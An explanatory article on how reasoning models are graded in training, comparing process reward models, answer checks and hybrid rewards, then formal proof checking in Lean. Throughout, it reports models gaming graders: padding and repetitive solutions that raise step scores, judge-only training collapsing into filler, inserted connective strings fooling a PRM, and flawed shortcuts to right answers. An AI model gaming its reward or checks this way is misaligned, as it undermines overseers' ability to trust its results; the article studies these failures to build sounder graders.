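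The two graders had trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison under controlled conditions with smaller models. They labelled one set of solutions in three ways. The large PRM graded each step, the same PRM gave each solution a single pass or fail, and a separate check compared the final answer with the correct one. Training on step labels gave the best grader at every amount of data. Training on the PRM's pass-or-fail labels also worked better than training on the answer check, probably because the answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. This is a fairer test of how much detailed labels help, though the small graders learned from a PRM's labels rather than people's.

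Even the large PRM missed errors that look reasonable. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags then match. The PRM accepted a solution that counted one successful exchange per colour, out of 30 possible exchanges, and answered 1/6. The correct answer is 2/6, or 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob chooses from are the colour Alice gave him.

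### Why answer checks came back

Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions. They did not test training a model on the PRM's scores, and developers have since found that training exposes a grader's weaknesses much more than choosing among solutions does.

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning problems using rules that checked the final answer and format. It gave three reasons for not using a PRM. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, because labels from models weren't good enough and labelling by people doesn't scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the PRM's reward, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek-AI still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions, but thought the benefit too small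 to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

Grading each step has become harder as models reason at greater length. PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake, which suits a solution written straight through. But if a model tries an idea, finds that it fails and starts again, labels of this kind would stop at the failed attempt, even though the later steps may be sound.

The PRM's advantage in choosing solutions has also shrunk in some tests. Zhang and colleagues had graders choose from eight solutions to each problem, written by a specialised mathematics model, on seven benchmarks. A majority vote was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. Their own best PRM, with 72 billion parameters, reached 69.3%, but a grader of the same size that scores whole solutions reached 68.9%. The small number of candidates may explain part of the difference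 from the 2023 results, since Lightman and colleagues' PRM gained more of an advantage as the number grew.

On ProcessBench, however, the 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 and the whole-solution grader only 38.9. In these tests, step labels helped little in choosing an answer but a great deal in diagnosing what went wrong.

### Finding the wrong step

Zhang and colleagues published these ProcessBench scores in January 2025. The two general models wrote critiques and were not specially trained as PRMs.

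| Grader | Grade-school problems | Olympiad-level problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (general reasoning model) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

A reasoning model that writes a critique already outperformed the best PRM, and the reasoning models of late 2026 would very likely score higher still. PRMs remain attractive when a developer has millions of steps to score, because most of them give a number without writing anything first.

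Step grading is most needed when a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, but PRMs do worse on these solutions than their average scores indicate. ProcessBench includes 521 of them. The results for each set of problems imply that the best PRM located the error in about 66% of these solutions and its 7-billion-parameter version in about 56%. The PRM trained on PRM800K located it in about 33%, and one that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's completion labels did so in less than 4%.

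Zhang and colleagues think PRMs have drifted towards grading outcomes because developers tune them by how often they choose a right answer. A PRM that correctly rejects a solution for reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes does worse on that measure than one that accepts it, because the answer is right. As evidence, the researchers found that four open PRMs each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

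The labels could also produce the same pattern. Math-Shepherd's PRM, one of the four, was trained on labels made from completions. As a wrong solution nears its end, the completer has fewer chances to correct it, so the label falls towards zero even if the mistake was much earlier. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would often give its lowest score to the last step, however its developers had tuned it.

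### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

Before training a model on PRM scores, Tiwari and colleagues tested two PRMs by altering solutions from ProcessBench. Rewording a solution should not change its score, while pairing it with the wrong question should lower the score sharply. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
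|---|---|---|
| Rewording the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs passed the rewording test, but Skywork's small penalty for invented assumptions is worrying. In one example, a solution assumes without justification that two numbers are both greater than 20. The calculation that follows may still be right, which could excuse a small deduction, but the solution doesn't answer the original question because it covers only numbers above 20.

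The results for swapped questions are inconsistent. Tiwari and colleagues write that the swap changed Qwen's scores little and usually lowered Skywork's by about 0.8, but the averages show a smaller drop for Skywork than for Qwen. Either way, Qwen often gave high scores to solutions to other problems. A PRM that checks for the first false line may find none, because each line can be correct for the question it was written to answer.

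The same team searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. Adding 100 word fragments, typically connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", tripled the average score Skywork-1.5B gave to wrong solutions on new problems, from 0.305 to 0.924. The search barely worked on the 7-billion-parameter version and failed on Qwen. Each result is based on only eight new solutions, but the differences suggest that some PRMs are easier to fool than others.

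Shihab and colleagues tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, roughly half of them with a planted error. They added restatements, swapped steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly", none of which affected the final answer. Even before these changes, the correlation between a PRM's score and whether the answer was right was at most 0.43, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

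Confident phrases lowered this correlation by at most 0.02 for these PRMs. Padding and reordering lowered it more. Reordering cut Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.38 to 0.23 and Skywork's from 0.41 to 0.30, while padding cut Qwen's from 0.43 to 0.35. Some of the drop from reordering may be justified, because people who checked a sample found that it had damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of cases. The researchers removed the invalid cases they identified, but people checked only 500 altered solutions in all, so others may have remained.

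Padding also raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth of its original value in 47.6% of solutions, though even a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 would count. The researchers' analysis of padding also assumes that a solution's total score is the mean of its step scores. If the total is instead the minimum or product of the step scores, an extra step can't raise it directly, though it may change how the PRM scores later steps. A developer using Qwen's PRM could therefore avoid much of this problem by using the minimum or product.

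### Are step labels necessary in principle?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome data can be nearly as informative as step data. They consider a fixed collection of n solutions, each with one total score that is the sum of hidden step scores. The learner picks the step-scoring function whose totals best fit the observed ones, by least squares. It then uses this function to estimate how well some other model would do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in that estimate is at most a constant times

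H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps in a solution. |R| is the number of scoring functions the learner considers, and the true one must be among them. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of how often the other model takes a step in a situation to how often the model that produced the data does.

The result relies on different solutions passing through the same positions. Suppose two opening steps lead to the same position, and solutions continue identically from there. If solutions with the first opening score 0.2 more in total on average, that opening must be worth 0.2 more than the other. With enough such overlaps, we can work out the step scores from the totals. Jia and colleagues conclude that step labels can reduce the amount of data needed by at most a factor polynomial in H. That factor can still be large in practice. Under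 their bound, doubling the length of solutions can require eight times as many solutions, if everything else stays the same.

Coverage is the assumption that is hard to satisfy for language models. A model's situation is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps in some solution, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million, and the bound is too loose to be of much use.

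The theorem also covers only existing data, whereas reinforcement learning generates new solutions during training. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that outcome rewards can still be enough in that setting, under suitable conditions. But they also constructed a two-step problem where a learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of parameters in the reward. With step rewards, the number of attempts grows roughly as d².

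Jia and colleagues also show that using completion labels directly as rewards in training, so that each step earns its chance of success, can lead to the wrong behaviour, while rewarding the change in that chance preserves the best strategy. If a step raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.625, it earns 0.125 for the change, and restating it earns nothing. If the rewards were the labels themselves, added up over the steps, the restatement would earn another 0.625. When the change is rewarded, a right answer reached from a starting chance of 0.5 earns 0.5 in total, however many steps it takes.

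In all these results, a step is good if it leads to a high total score, which for an answer check means the right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 therefore gets full credit, because it gives 1/4, and more solutions to the same problem wouldn't change that. Outcome data can reveal the error only if they include fractions such as 26/64, where cancelling the sixes gives the wrong answer, and if the grader recognises that it is the same move. Something like this may explain why the grader that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers came to agree with people about individual steps.

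## How can answer checks and reasoning grades be combined?

The simplest hybrid reward is a weighted sum of the two grades:

R = λ · process + (1 − λ) · outcome.

The reward is a weighted average of the outcome grade, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the process grade, which runs from 0 to 1. The weight on the process grade is λ. With λ = 0.7, a wrong solution with a process grade of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.63. A right solution with a process grade of 0.3 gets 0.51 (0.21 for its reasoning and 0.30 for its answer), so training on this reward would favour the wrong solution.

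To prevent this, the reward for a right answer, 1 − λ, has to be larger than λΔ, where Δ is the most by which a wrong solution's process grade can exceed a right one's. Rearranging gives λ < 1/(1 + Δ). If Δ is 0.6, as in the example, λ must be below 0.625. In the worst case Δ is 1, and λ must be below 0.5.

### Why a small weight isn't enough

A small λ limits the influence of the process grade only when a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, each earns λ times its process grade. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation then cancels λ, so a weight of 0.01 favours the most fluent wrong solution as strongly as a weight of 0.9. λ also cancels when every attempt is right.

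Groups in which every attempt is wrong, or every attempt is right, are common, and the answer check gives no training signal in them. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 39.9% after one round of training. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an answer check alone. As it solved more problems, the share of its attempts that gave no training signal rose from about 40% to 69%. Arunkumar and Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, also report that outcome-only rewards saturate and stop providing a training signal, in a task about rules for authorising access where a program could check the reasons the model cited. A process grade therefore has most to add in the groups where the answer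 check can't counteract it.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a weighted mix of an answer check and a process reward model (PRM) on three small models. For all three, average accuracy over five benchmarks was lower with the mix than with the answer check alone: 35.3% against 37.2%, 47.3% against 49.9%, and 15.7% against 23.6%. The models learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised their average step score. As Ye and colleagues describe the mix, the outcome reward was +1 or −1 and the process score had a weight of 0.8, so a right answer should always have outranked a wrong one. The lower accuracy therefore probably came from comparisons between solutions with the same outcome.

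Adding up points also causes problems within a process grade. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical advice scored by adding up rubric points. A model could miss the one decision that mattered and make up the points with advice nobody had asked for. In one response, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the loss in quality.

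### When a program can check the steps

One experiment seems to favour a large weight on the process. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K's grade-school problems with five values of that weight. The untrained model solved 33.1% of the test problems.

| Weight on the process grade (λ) | Right answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
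| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% |

Here, a program computed the process grade by comparing the model's intermediate calculations with those in a reference solution. The grade was the share that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. A fluent solution with the wrong numbers would get a low grade, so a λ of 0.9 was much safer than it would be if a judge graded the reasoning. The reference's last calculation is usually the answer, so even the steps-only reward partly checked the answer.

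The result therefore supports checking steps against ground truth where a reference solution makes that possible, but it is only weak evidence about grades from a learned model. Agrawal and colleagues' model did far worse on GSM8K when trained only on a PRM's scores than when trained on an answer check.

Matching the reference's numbers didn't make the derivations sound, either. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the steps-only model's derivations were valid, compared with 40% for the answer-only model, 60% for the model with λ = 0.9 and 56% for the untrained one. According to the paper's abstract, steps-only training leads to higher step validity, but these figures contradict that. A program that checks each number can miss contradictions between steps. The steps-only model's solutions also differed in length from the reference solutions by an average of 6.5 steps.

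With 45 questions, the gap between 22% and 60% is about four standard errors, but the gap between 22% and 40% is less than two. Each model also comes from a single training run, so the dip at λ = 0.1 could be due to chance.

### Grading the reasoning only after the answer passes

Multiplying the grades instead of adding them gives every wrong answer zero, however well its reasoning reads. *StructReward* (2026), a method for problems that include images, uses a version of this. A right answer earns 0.25, up to 0.75 more for steps that match a reference, and a small bonus if the last step agrees with the stated answer. A wrong answer can earn only the 0.10 for correct formatting.

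Multiplying the reasoning grade by the answer check stops wrong answers from earning reward, but it may teach the model little more than the answer check alone does. Tan and colleagues compared this reward with others on Qwen2.5-7B. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw a reference solution and graded the reasoning 0 if it was fatally flawed, 0.5 if it had minor faults and 1 if it was fully correct. The table shows each model's best accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

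| Reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check | 46.3% |
| Judge's grade | 44.0% |
| Answer check × judge's grade | 46.7% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

With the judge's grade alone, accuracy later fell to 2.4% while the reward reached its maximum. The reference solution didn't prevent this. The model had learned to write very long responses, which eventually became memorised filler unrelated to the question.

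PAPO, a method from Tan and colleagues, calculates two advantages and adds them. The outcome advantage compares each attempt with the whole group. The process advantage compares right answers only with one another, and wrong answers get no process advantage. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong, three are right with a process grade of 1, and one is right with a process grade of 0.5. Multiplying the answer and process grades gives the flawed solution an advantage of +0.13, so training slightly reinforces it. PAPO gives it +1 for the answer and −1.73 for the reasoning, a total of −0.73. Training then discourages it, but less than the wrong answers, which get −1.

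Tan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to groups in which every answer is right. But PAPO and multiplication give identical advantages in those groups, so the difference between them must begin in mixed groups like the one above.

With eight attempts per problem, as in these experiments, a right answer always gets a higher advantage than a wrong one, but with sixteen it might not. If twelve of the sixteen are right and only one of those twelve has flawed reasoning, that solution gets 0.58 for its answer and −3.32 for its reasoning, a total of −2.74, while each wrong answer gets −1.73. A developer using larger groups would need to cap the process advantage. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this by adding the rubric part as a bounded adjustment to each step.

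Other results support the improvement from PAPO. PAPO raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.3% to 59.8%, averaged over three training runs. Random grades in place of the judge's did worse than the answer check alone, and rewarding longer right answers helped only briefly. The judge's grades matched the majority verdict of three people on 94.6% of 332 solutions with right answers. When Tan and colleagues used a larger judge and a finer grading scale, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose further, to 54.7%.

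*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule whose effect changes as the model improves. A right answer earns +1 if the reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, while a wrong answer earns −1. A flawed solution's advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, because the group's average reward is then below zero. With 3 sound, 3 flawed and 10 wrong attempts, each flawed one has an advantage of +0.56. This falls to −0.56 when the model improves to 10 sound, 3 flawed and 3 wrong attempts.

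Ding and colleagues chose this rule because flawed solutions with right answers seemed useful early in training, when the model could hardly produce sound ones. Penalising them as heavily as wrong answers from the start slowed early progress but gave better final results. With an ordinary answer check, around 30% of right answers had flawed solutions throughout training.

They tested the rule on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and report better accuracy and fewer flawed solutions. None of the training comparisons here used a larger model, so it is unknown how much these methods would help the strongest models of 2026. Those models solve more of their training problems, so they have less to learn from an answer check, but their flaws may also be harder for a grader to spot.

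This kind of hybrid depends on how well the grader recognises flaws. Many of the graders that Ding and colleagues tried were overcritical, objecting to trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. They therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to find the first wrong step in solutions that reached the right answer. The grader received a higher reward the closer its chosen step was to the actual first error, which reduced the benefit of guessing "flawed" without finding the flaw.

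### Discarding solutions on which the grades conflict

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses process scores to choose which solutions to train on, while the answer check alone sets the reward. The model might write 16 solutions, and PROF keeps 8 for training. It ranks the correct ones by average step score and keeps the highest. It picks the wrong ones either at random or from those with the lowest scores, and keeps the numbers of correct and wrong solutions as equal as it can. The process score still has some influence, because a polished correct solution is more likely to be kept, but a wrong answer can't get a positive reward however polished its reasoning is.

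The better of PROF's two versions beat the answer check on all three models, scoring 40.2% against 37.2%, 51.7% against 49.9%, and 25.4% against 23.6%. It still helped the 7-billion-parameter model when Ye and colleagues replaced the PRM with a much weaker one. On the third model, from Meta's Llama family, the version that also ranks wrong solutions scored 22.7%, below the answer check's 23.6%.

The filter is fairly crude. Claude, acting as a judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of one model's right answers. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that discarding half at random would have removed. About 18% of the remaining answers were still flawed, and the filter also discarded about 44% of the sound solutions.

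*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) suggests a reason. It sorted solutions by whether the answer was right and whether the process was valid, then scored them with two process reward models (PRMs). The scores followed the answer much more closely than the process. Solutions that reached the right answer through an invalid process scored about as well as fully correct ones, and solutions with a valid process but a wrong answer scored almost as badly as those with neither right. A PRM like this adds little information once the answer has been checked.

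Claude found flaws in 26% of the untrained model's right answers, compared with 8% after training with the answer check alone and 6% after training with PROF. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without any process grade.

Filtering doesn't have to take more computing than ordinary training. Ye and colleagues count one unit of computing for generating a solution and three for training on it, plus the computing needed to run the PRM. Generating 16 solutions and training on all of them takes 64 units. Generating 16, scoring them with a PRM as large as the model and training on 8 takes 16 + 16 + 24, or 56. With a PRM several times larger than the model, the saving disappears.

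### Learning from wrong answers

The opposite approach is to use the process grade where there are no right answers to learn from. VeriGate uses only the answer check when a group has both right and wrong answers, and gives no reward signal when all the answers are right. It uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong. Each step is then scored by adding up the PRM's scores from that step to the end, and VeriGate compares this sum with the average for all steps in the group.

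The table gives the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over six benchmarks, calculated from Agrawal and colleagues' results for each one.

| Training signal | PRM always on | PRM on only when every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step-by-step rewards | 21.7% | 27.8% |

With an ordinary answer check, the score was 24.8%. Restricting when the process reward model (PRM) operates mattered more than which of the two ways its scores were used. The 7-billion-parameter model improved less, from 42.0% to 43.6%.

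Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these figures are averages of the relative gain on each benchmark. For the larger model, going from 2 to 3 correct answers out of 30 on the AIME counts as a 50% gain.

They also prove that adding the same amount to every step's reward in a group, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, doesn't change what the model learns. So a trick brings no benefit if every attempt uses it. The proof doesn't cover tricks that only some attempts use, such as writing more steps. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a four-step solution earns 2 and the first step of an eight-step solution earns 4, so the longer wrong solution has the advantage.

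To test for gaming, Agrawal and colleagues used a second PRM to score the models' solutions to hard problems. The model trained only on the first PRM's scores averaged 0.51 from the first PRM and 0.03 from the second. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its solutions were less tailored to one grader. Both models solved less than 2% of these problems correctly.

PROGRS, the method of Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, keeps the PRM on throughout but treats right and wrong answers differently. If S is a solution's process score and m is the average score of the wrong solutions in its group, the adjusted score is

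S for a right answer,

S − m for a wrong answer.

PROGRS multiplies the adjusted score by a fixed weight and adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage. The fluent solution that puts the maximum at 3/4 had a process score of 0.736, and the wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643, so its bonus before weighting was only 0.093. If every solution in the group is wrong, that bonus still makes the model more likely to produce the 3/4 solution. But PROGRS doesn't divide the bonus by the standard deviation, so a small weight keeps the bonus small.

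Centring acts partly as an extra reward for right answers, because Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract a constant only from the wrong solutions. In this example, that widens the gap between right and wrong by 0.643 before weighting. They argue that centring leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces noise, which would be true if they subtracted the same constant from every solution.

The results fit this reading. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500, averaged over ten evaluation runs, compared with 69.7% when trained with only an answer check and twice as many attempts per problem. Without centring, it scored 67.8%, so adding the raw process scores was worse than adding none. At 7 billion parameters, PROGRS scored higher than the answer check on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but lower on problems from the AMC, another American competition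 (57.0% against 66.0%).

HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), combines an answer checker with a reward model that grades whole solutions. To keep right and wrong answers apart, it rescales the reward model's scores to lie within a narrow band around 0 for answers the checker rejects and around 1 for those it accepts. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 62.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 58.3% when trained with the checker alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. As with a small λ, a narrow band does little to limit the reward model's influence when every answer is wrong, because dividing the scores by their standard deviation spreads them out again.

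HERO also gives some credit to right answers that the checker wrongly rejects. On 750 responses to problems with awkward answers, three rule-based checkers accepted at most 1.6% of the wrong answers but only 10% to 68% of the right ones. The reward model accepted 62% to 92% of the right answers and 18% to 46% of the wrong ones, depending on the threshold. On test problems whose answers are hard to check, HERO averaged 66.3%, compared with 57.1% for training with the checker alone.

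Tao and colleagues found that grading differences among wrong answers was more useful than grading differences among right ones, while Ye and colleagues found the reverse. Difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, since a weak model on hard problems produces many groups of answers with none right, and a strong model on easy problems produces many with none wrong. A developer can count both kinds of group before choosing a method.

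### Using both grades to score a model

Hybrid grading is simpler in a benchmark, because the model being scored doesn't learn from the grades. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the judge the known answer and states whether the solution reached it. The judge then marks the reasoning separately, on scales such as coherence and the validity of the steps. The prompt includes a warning that a right answer with poor reasoning can still score low. This may help, but judges often fail to find errors in the reasoning when the answer is right, so the benchmark's developer still needs to measure how many errors they miss.

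The strictest rule passes a solution only if both its answer and its reasoning pass. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 solutions have right answers and sound reasoning, 20 have right answers but unsound reasoning, and 30 have wrong answers. An answer check that accepts 93% of right answers and 1.4% of wrong ones would pass about 66 solutions. If solutions also had to pass a judge like the one that checked solutions in the study of "miracle steps", which passed 83% of the sound solutions and 3% of the unsound ones, about 39 would pass. The answer check alone passes 16 more than the 50 sound solutions, and the combination passes 11 fewer, mostly because the judge rejects sound work.

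Reporting the share of right answers and the share with sound reasoning separately is therefore more informative than reporting a single combined score. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for testing PRMs, because telling right answers from wrong ones and finding faulty steps are different abilities. It also warns that using the same family of judges for both the training reward and the final evaluation is circular. A different judge, a sample marked by people or a mechanical check gives better evidence.

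The table compares the three kinds of grading. Its error rates come from different tests, so they show only roughly how often each kind of grading errs. The process rates come from three LLM judges grading university proofs, and the hybrid rates assume the answer check and judge in the example above.

| | Outcome grading | Process grading | Hybrid grading (both must pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it needs** | A known answer in a form that a program can compare | A judge with a rubric, or a PRM trained on step labels | A known answer and a process grader |
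| **False passes** | Up to about 2% of wrong answers, but nearly all unsound solutions with right answers | 38–75% of wrong proofs | Under 2% of wrong answers and about 3% of unsound solutions with right answers |
| **False fails** | 7–14% of right answers on typical training problems, and 32–90% when answers are hard to match | 3–12% of correct proofs | About 23% of sound solutions with right answers |
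| **Cost** | Almost nothing per solution once the answer is known | A model run for every solution, plus the cost of labels or rubrics | An answer check for every solution, plus a model run for each one that passes |
| **How a model can game it** | Guessing, recalling the answer or using an unsound shortcut | Writing padded, confident or empty text that scores well | Reaching the right answer by a shortcut, then polishing the reasoning |

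## What counts as ground truth when the answer is a proof?

Most proofs have no final answer to check, but two substitutes come close to ground truth. One is to write the proof in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. The other is to have a grader mark an ordinary written proof against a reference solution and a marking scheme.

### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs as code. In Lean, a statement is a type (a description of a kind of object), and proving it means constructing an object of that type, as *ProofBridge* (2025) explains. For example, a proof that every whole number has a larger one is a function that takes any whole number n and returns a number, say n + 1, together with a proof that it is larger than n. A small program called the kernel checks that the function's type matches the statement.

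People rarely write these objects by hand. They use commands called tactics, which search for a proof and build the object. Lecture notes from MIT describe both tactics and model-written code as "untrusted search", because only the kernel has to be right. The kernel will reject a model's bad attempts, however many it produces and however well they read.

Lean can also list every axiom that a proof uses. This exposes a model that has assumed the hard step as an axiom, but not one that has added the hard step to the theorem as a condition. Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, gives an example from his own work in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. He thought he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. When he rewrote the proof in Lean, the kernel accepted a theorem that used only the standard axioms, but the theorem included a condition that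 he had never proved. His manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, when it needed to show that their values are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t = 0. To write the proof in Lean, he had to state the missing claim, and he then saw for himself that his sixty pages contained no proof of it.

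### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

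That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is worse. Suppose the statement covered only positive numbers but required c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ would exceed cⁿ, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of something that isn't Fermat's Last Theorem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that mismatches between formal and informal statements are not rare.

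Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it can still take a lot of work. A statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of checked mathematics. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence against some mistakes, such as leaving out a group, which would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But a definition that let in too many groups could leave the theorem true and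 weaker than intended.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why an outsider should look at the statement first. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Three papers without it have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean's kernel catches. Nobody has checked all the papers, so the three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the rest.

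For about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main theorem. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining papers to fail the tests below, but nobody had yet run them on many of those papers.

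### Four tests, and the Riemann hypothesis

The Xena post lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a theorem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of primes, passed all four. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, written with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the table draws on.

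| Question | Evidence for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
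| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

Compiling a formal proof can be a practical obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, cut off from his files, because AI-written code can in theory delete them.

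Code like that could also interfere with Lean while it compiles. The communities therefore ran the validity checks on an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code to run. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of similar checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), needed care at s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must return something everywhere, so Mathlib's version gives a number there that nobody chose. If that number had been zero, s = 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. Fukui reports that the number is about −0.98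 and that the current statement excludes s = 1 anyway.

Because other people had written the statement beforehand, Alpöge couldn't have made the problem easier by adjusting the definitions. A statement needs more scrutiny when a model writes both it and the proof, because the model could make the problem easier in this way.

### Marking against a reference and a scheme

Most proofs are still written in ordinary language and can be difficult to translate into Lean. A judge can grade them against a reference solution and a marking scheme.

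Ma et al. measured how much each helps on ProofBench, a set of 435 solutions by language models to 145 competition problems. Experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7. The table gives the average difference between the experts' marks and those of three judges.

| What the judge saw besides the proof | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 1.68 | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.37 |
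| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.83 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 2.20 |

The scheme helped more than the reference solution. Adding the reference to the scheme made little difference for o3 and GPT-5 and seems to have made GPT-4o worse. A developer may still need a reference, because a model wrote each scheme from one.

Much of the improvement came from less lenient marking. Given only the problem, o3 marked proofs 0.92 points higher than the experts did on average. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3's average almost matched the experts', but GPT-4o's was still 1.82 points too high. On one Putnam problem, o3 called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 when it had only the problem. With both aids, it detected that a central inequality fails in some cases and gave the proof 1. Ma et al. read the 20 proofs whose marks changed most with the aids and found that 80% were well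 presented but had fundamental errors.

The judges used the same marking schemes as the experts, so some of the gain may come from copying the experts' marking habits. When Ma et al. used newly generated schemes instead, o3's marks moved further from the experts'. A developer who writes a new scheme should expect somewhat larger errors than those in the table.

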